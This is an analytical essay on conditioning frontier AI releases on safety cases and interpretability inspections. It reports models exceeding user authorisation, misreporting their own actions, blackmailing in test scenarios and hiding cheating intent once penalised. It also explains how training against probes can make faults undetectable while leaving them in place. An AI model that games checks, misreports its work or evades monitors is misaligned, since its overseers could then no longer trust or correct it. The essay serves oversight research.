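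For a model like that, the developer has to rely on controls or on the model's dispositions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, mostly describes controls. Frontier models train without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. These controls help regardless of why a model misbehaves, so developers can build them without understanding its weights. But to claim that a model wouldn't misuse an ability it has, a developer needs to know why it behaves well in tests. Evidence from the model's internals is most valuable for this claim. As models become more capable, more of a safety case will have to rest on controls and dispositions, the two arguments that are harder to support.

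The developer that wants to release the model also writes its safety case, and similar arrangements have failed badly in other industries. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the air force had completed a safety case for it shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

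### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest recent case of a developer applying a condition against its own interest. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

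The trigger was a planned release, the evidence came from behavioural tests, and the company decided. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a similar decision process for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result, with no vote for anyone outside the company.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but says that leaving such decisions to any private company is "negligent and naive". The delay hurt OpenAI just before a developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Another company, or OpenAI in a worse year, might choose differently. Jackson also mentions that the UK AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, made more unsanctioned attacks in simulations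 than earlier OpenAI models did. A deployment condition that compares each model with its predecessor depends heavily on how good the predecessor was.

A failed test is also easier to interpret than a later pass. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Better scores alone wouldn't show that the company had removed the cause of the deception, for the same reason as with Anthropic's blackmail scenarios. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez therefore asks for research into the mechanisms behind the behaviour and evidence that an improvement holds beyond the tests that revealed the problem.

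### Amodei's brain scan and the White House's research programme

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tying the release of models to how well developers understand them. *The Urgency of Interpretability* looks forward to a "brain scan" for models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems they found, and scan it again, as doctors do with a tumour. Amodei expected these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

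The essay gives two dates for interpretability, and people often quote only the earlier one. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bet that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before these diagnostic methods were ready.

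2027 is a few weeks away, and the published evidence falls well short of Amodei's goal. In *AuditBench*, even the best tools found planted faults only somewhat more than half the time, and Anthropic's interpretability team has moved to narrower projects. But some of what he wanted has happened, since a release document included evidence from experiments on the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Amodei did not want governments to require interpretability tests yet, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. California's SB 53 now makes large developers publish their safety policies, but doesn't make them use interpretability. Amodei also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly to give democracies a lead of one or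 two years, some of which they could use to make interpretability work. The lead only helps if the leading companies slow down when they have it. The pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 lasted about two weeks at most.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, and describes this as an obstacle to using advanced AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and events at which academics test AI systems for flaws, but it sets no conditions on release. One can therefore accept that models are opaque and conclude only that the government should pay for research. Anyone arguing for a restriction must also show that waiting for the research is too dangerous or unfair to the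 people affected.

### Could any frontier model pass?

Suppose a legislature required the most capable models to pass an inspection before deployment. If inspectors had to establish that a model contains nothing dangerous, no frontier model could pass, because present methods can't establish that. Some people would welcome this result, but the requirement would then amount to a ban on frontier models, and its supporters should defend it as one.

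A graded condition would depend on how good the search was. Inspectors might receive 20 copies of the model, each with a fault planted by someone else, and have to find at least 15 of the faults before anyone relied on their verdict about the original. They would also examine unaltered copies, to show how often they raise false alarms. Twenty copies would give only a rough estimate of the inspectors' success rate, though, because a team that finds 15 of 20 faults could have a true rate anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. If it finds 75 of 100, the range narrows to between 65 and 83 per cent.

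The permitted use could then depend on the result. If inspectors who find half of planted faults report none in a model, it might be allowed as a chatbot whose users check its answers. An agent that runs a company's payments unsupervised would need a clean report from inspectors who find a much larger share. This answers the objection that the condition is impossible to meet. However, a model that passes may still contain faults the inspectors missed, especially if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

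### Reassuring stories and careful developers

A developer that needs a favourable report has a reason to produce a reassuring explanation. Its researchers choose which directions to examine, what to name them and which experiments to publish. If a direction is active on passages about both caution and concealment, the name they give it is partly a matter of taste. As the Nimrod case shows, a report can be misleading even if nobody lies.

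The natural response is to use independent inspectors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces assessments by the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This is a real improvement on self-inspection, but the developer still decides whom to invite, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A public body could assign the inspectors and require them to record what they expect from an experiment before they run it. That would answer most of the objection, although inspectors can also accept an explanation because it is neat.

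The condition could also put careful developers at a disadvantage. A company that examines its model closely will find more to worry about than one that hardly looks, and it will lose customers while it deals with what it finds. Common rules are the obvious answer, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised requirements and for public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

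On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross without showing that its safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. This comes closer than any other proposal from a large developer to making progress depend on understanding. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of the trigger, but it hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer must show to pass. The check may also get harder to pass as models improve, since OpenAI's research found that models that predict text better also tend to be better at reasoning without writing down the steps.

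Common rules would remove the disadvantage only among companies that have to follow them. A developer in another country could still publish a model that had passed no inspection, and anyone could download it. Inspection also has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget, so it should be required only above a level of capability that few small companies reach.

### Training a model to pass

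The most serious difficulty is that training can ruin the inspection tool. The test-recognition probe in the earlier example computed 2x − y − 1, which gave a safety test at (2, 1) a score of 2 and an ordinary request at (0.5, 1) a score of −1. Suppose the developer now trains the model with a penalty for high scores. Training can avoid the penalty by moving the activations for safety tests to (1, 2), which also score −1. The probe then gives both kinds of text the same score, so the inspector can't use it to tell them apart. But the activations still differ, so the model's later layers can recognise tests as well as before.

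Experiments show that this can happen in real models. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would get harmful answers from a model while keeping its activations looking harmless. These inputs often cut the share of harmful cases a probe caught from 100 per cent to 0, and still got harmful answers about 90 per cent of the time. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

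Amodei's medical comparison fails if the treatment is training that uses the scan as its target. Such training changes a model's weights in whatever way lowers the penalty, which can mean making the problem undetectable without removing it, whereas a tumour doesn't change shape to evade the scanner. A clean second scan is therefore poor evidence of a cure.

Keeping the tools out of training is the usual reply, and it would help. A law could forbid developers to use a listed inspection method as a training signal, or let inspectors keep some methods secret. But a developer can weaken a tool without training on it. Suppose an inspection misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. A developer whose model fails could adjust and resubmit it until a version passes. If the model stays dangerous and the inspection's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes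 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This could happen even if the inspectors were honest and the developer sincerely believed that its last adjustment had worked.

Inspectors would therefore need to know how many versions had failed and what the developer changed each time. They should examine later versions with methods they hadn't used before, though they may run out of them. Forbidding any repair after a failed inspection would avoid the problem but waste much of the value of finding a fault. Until researchers can show that a repair removed a fault rather than hid it, a failed inspection will be better evidence than a later pass.
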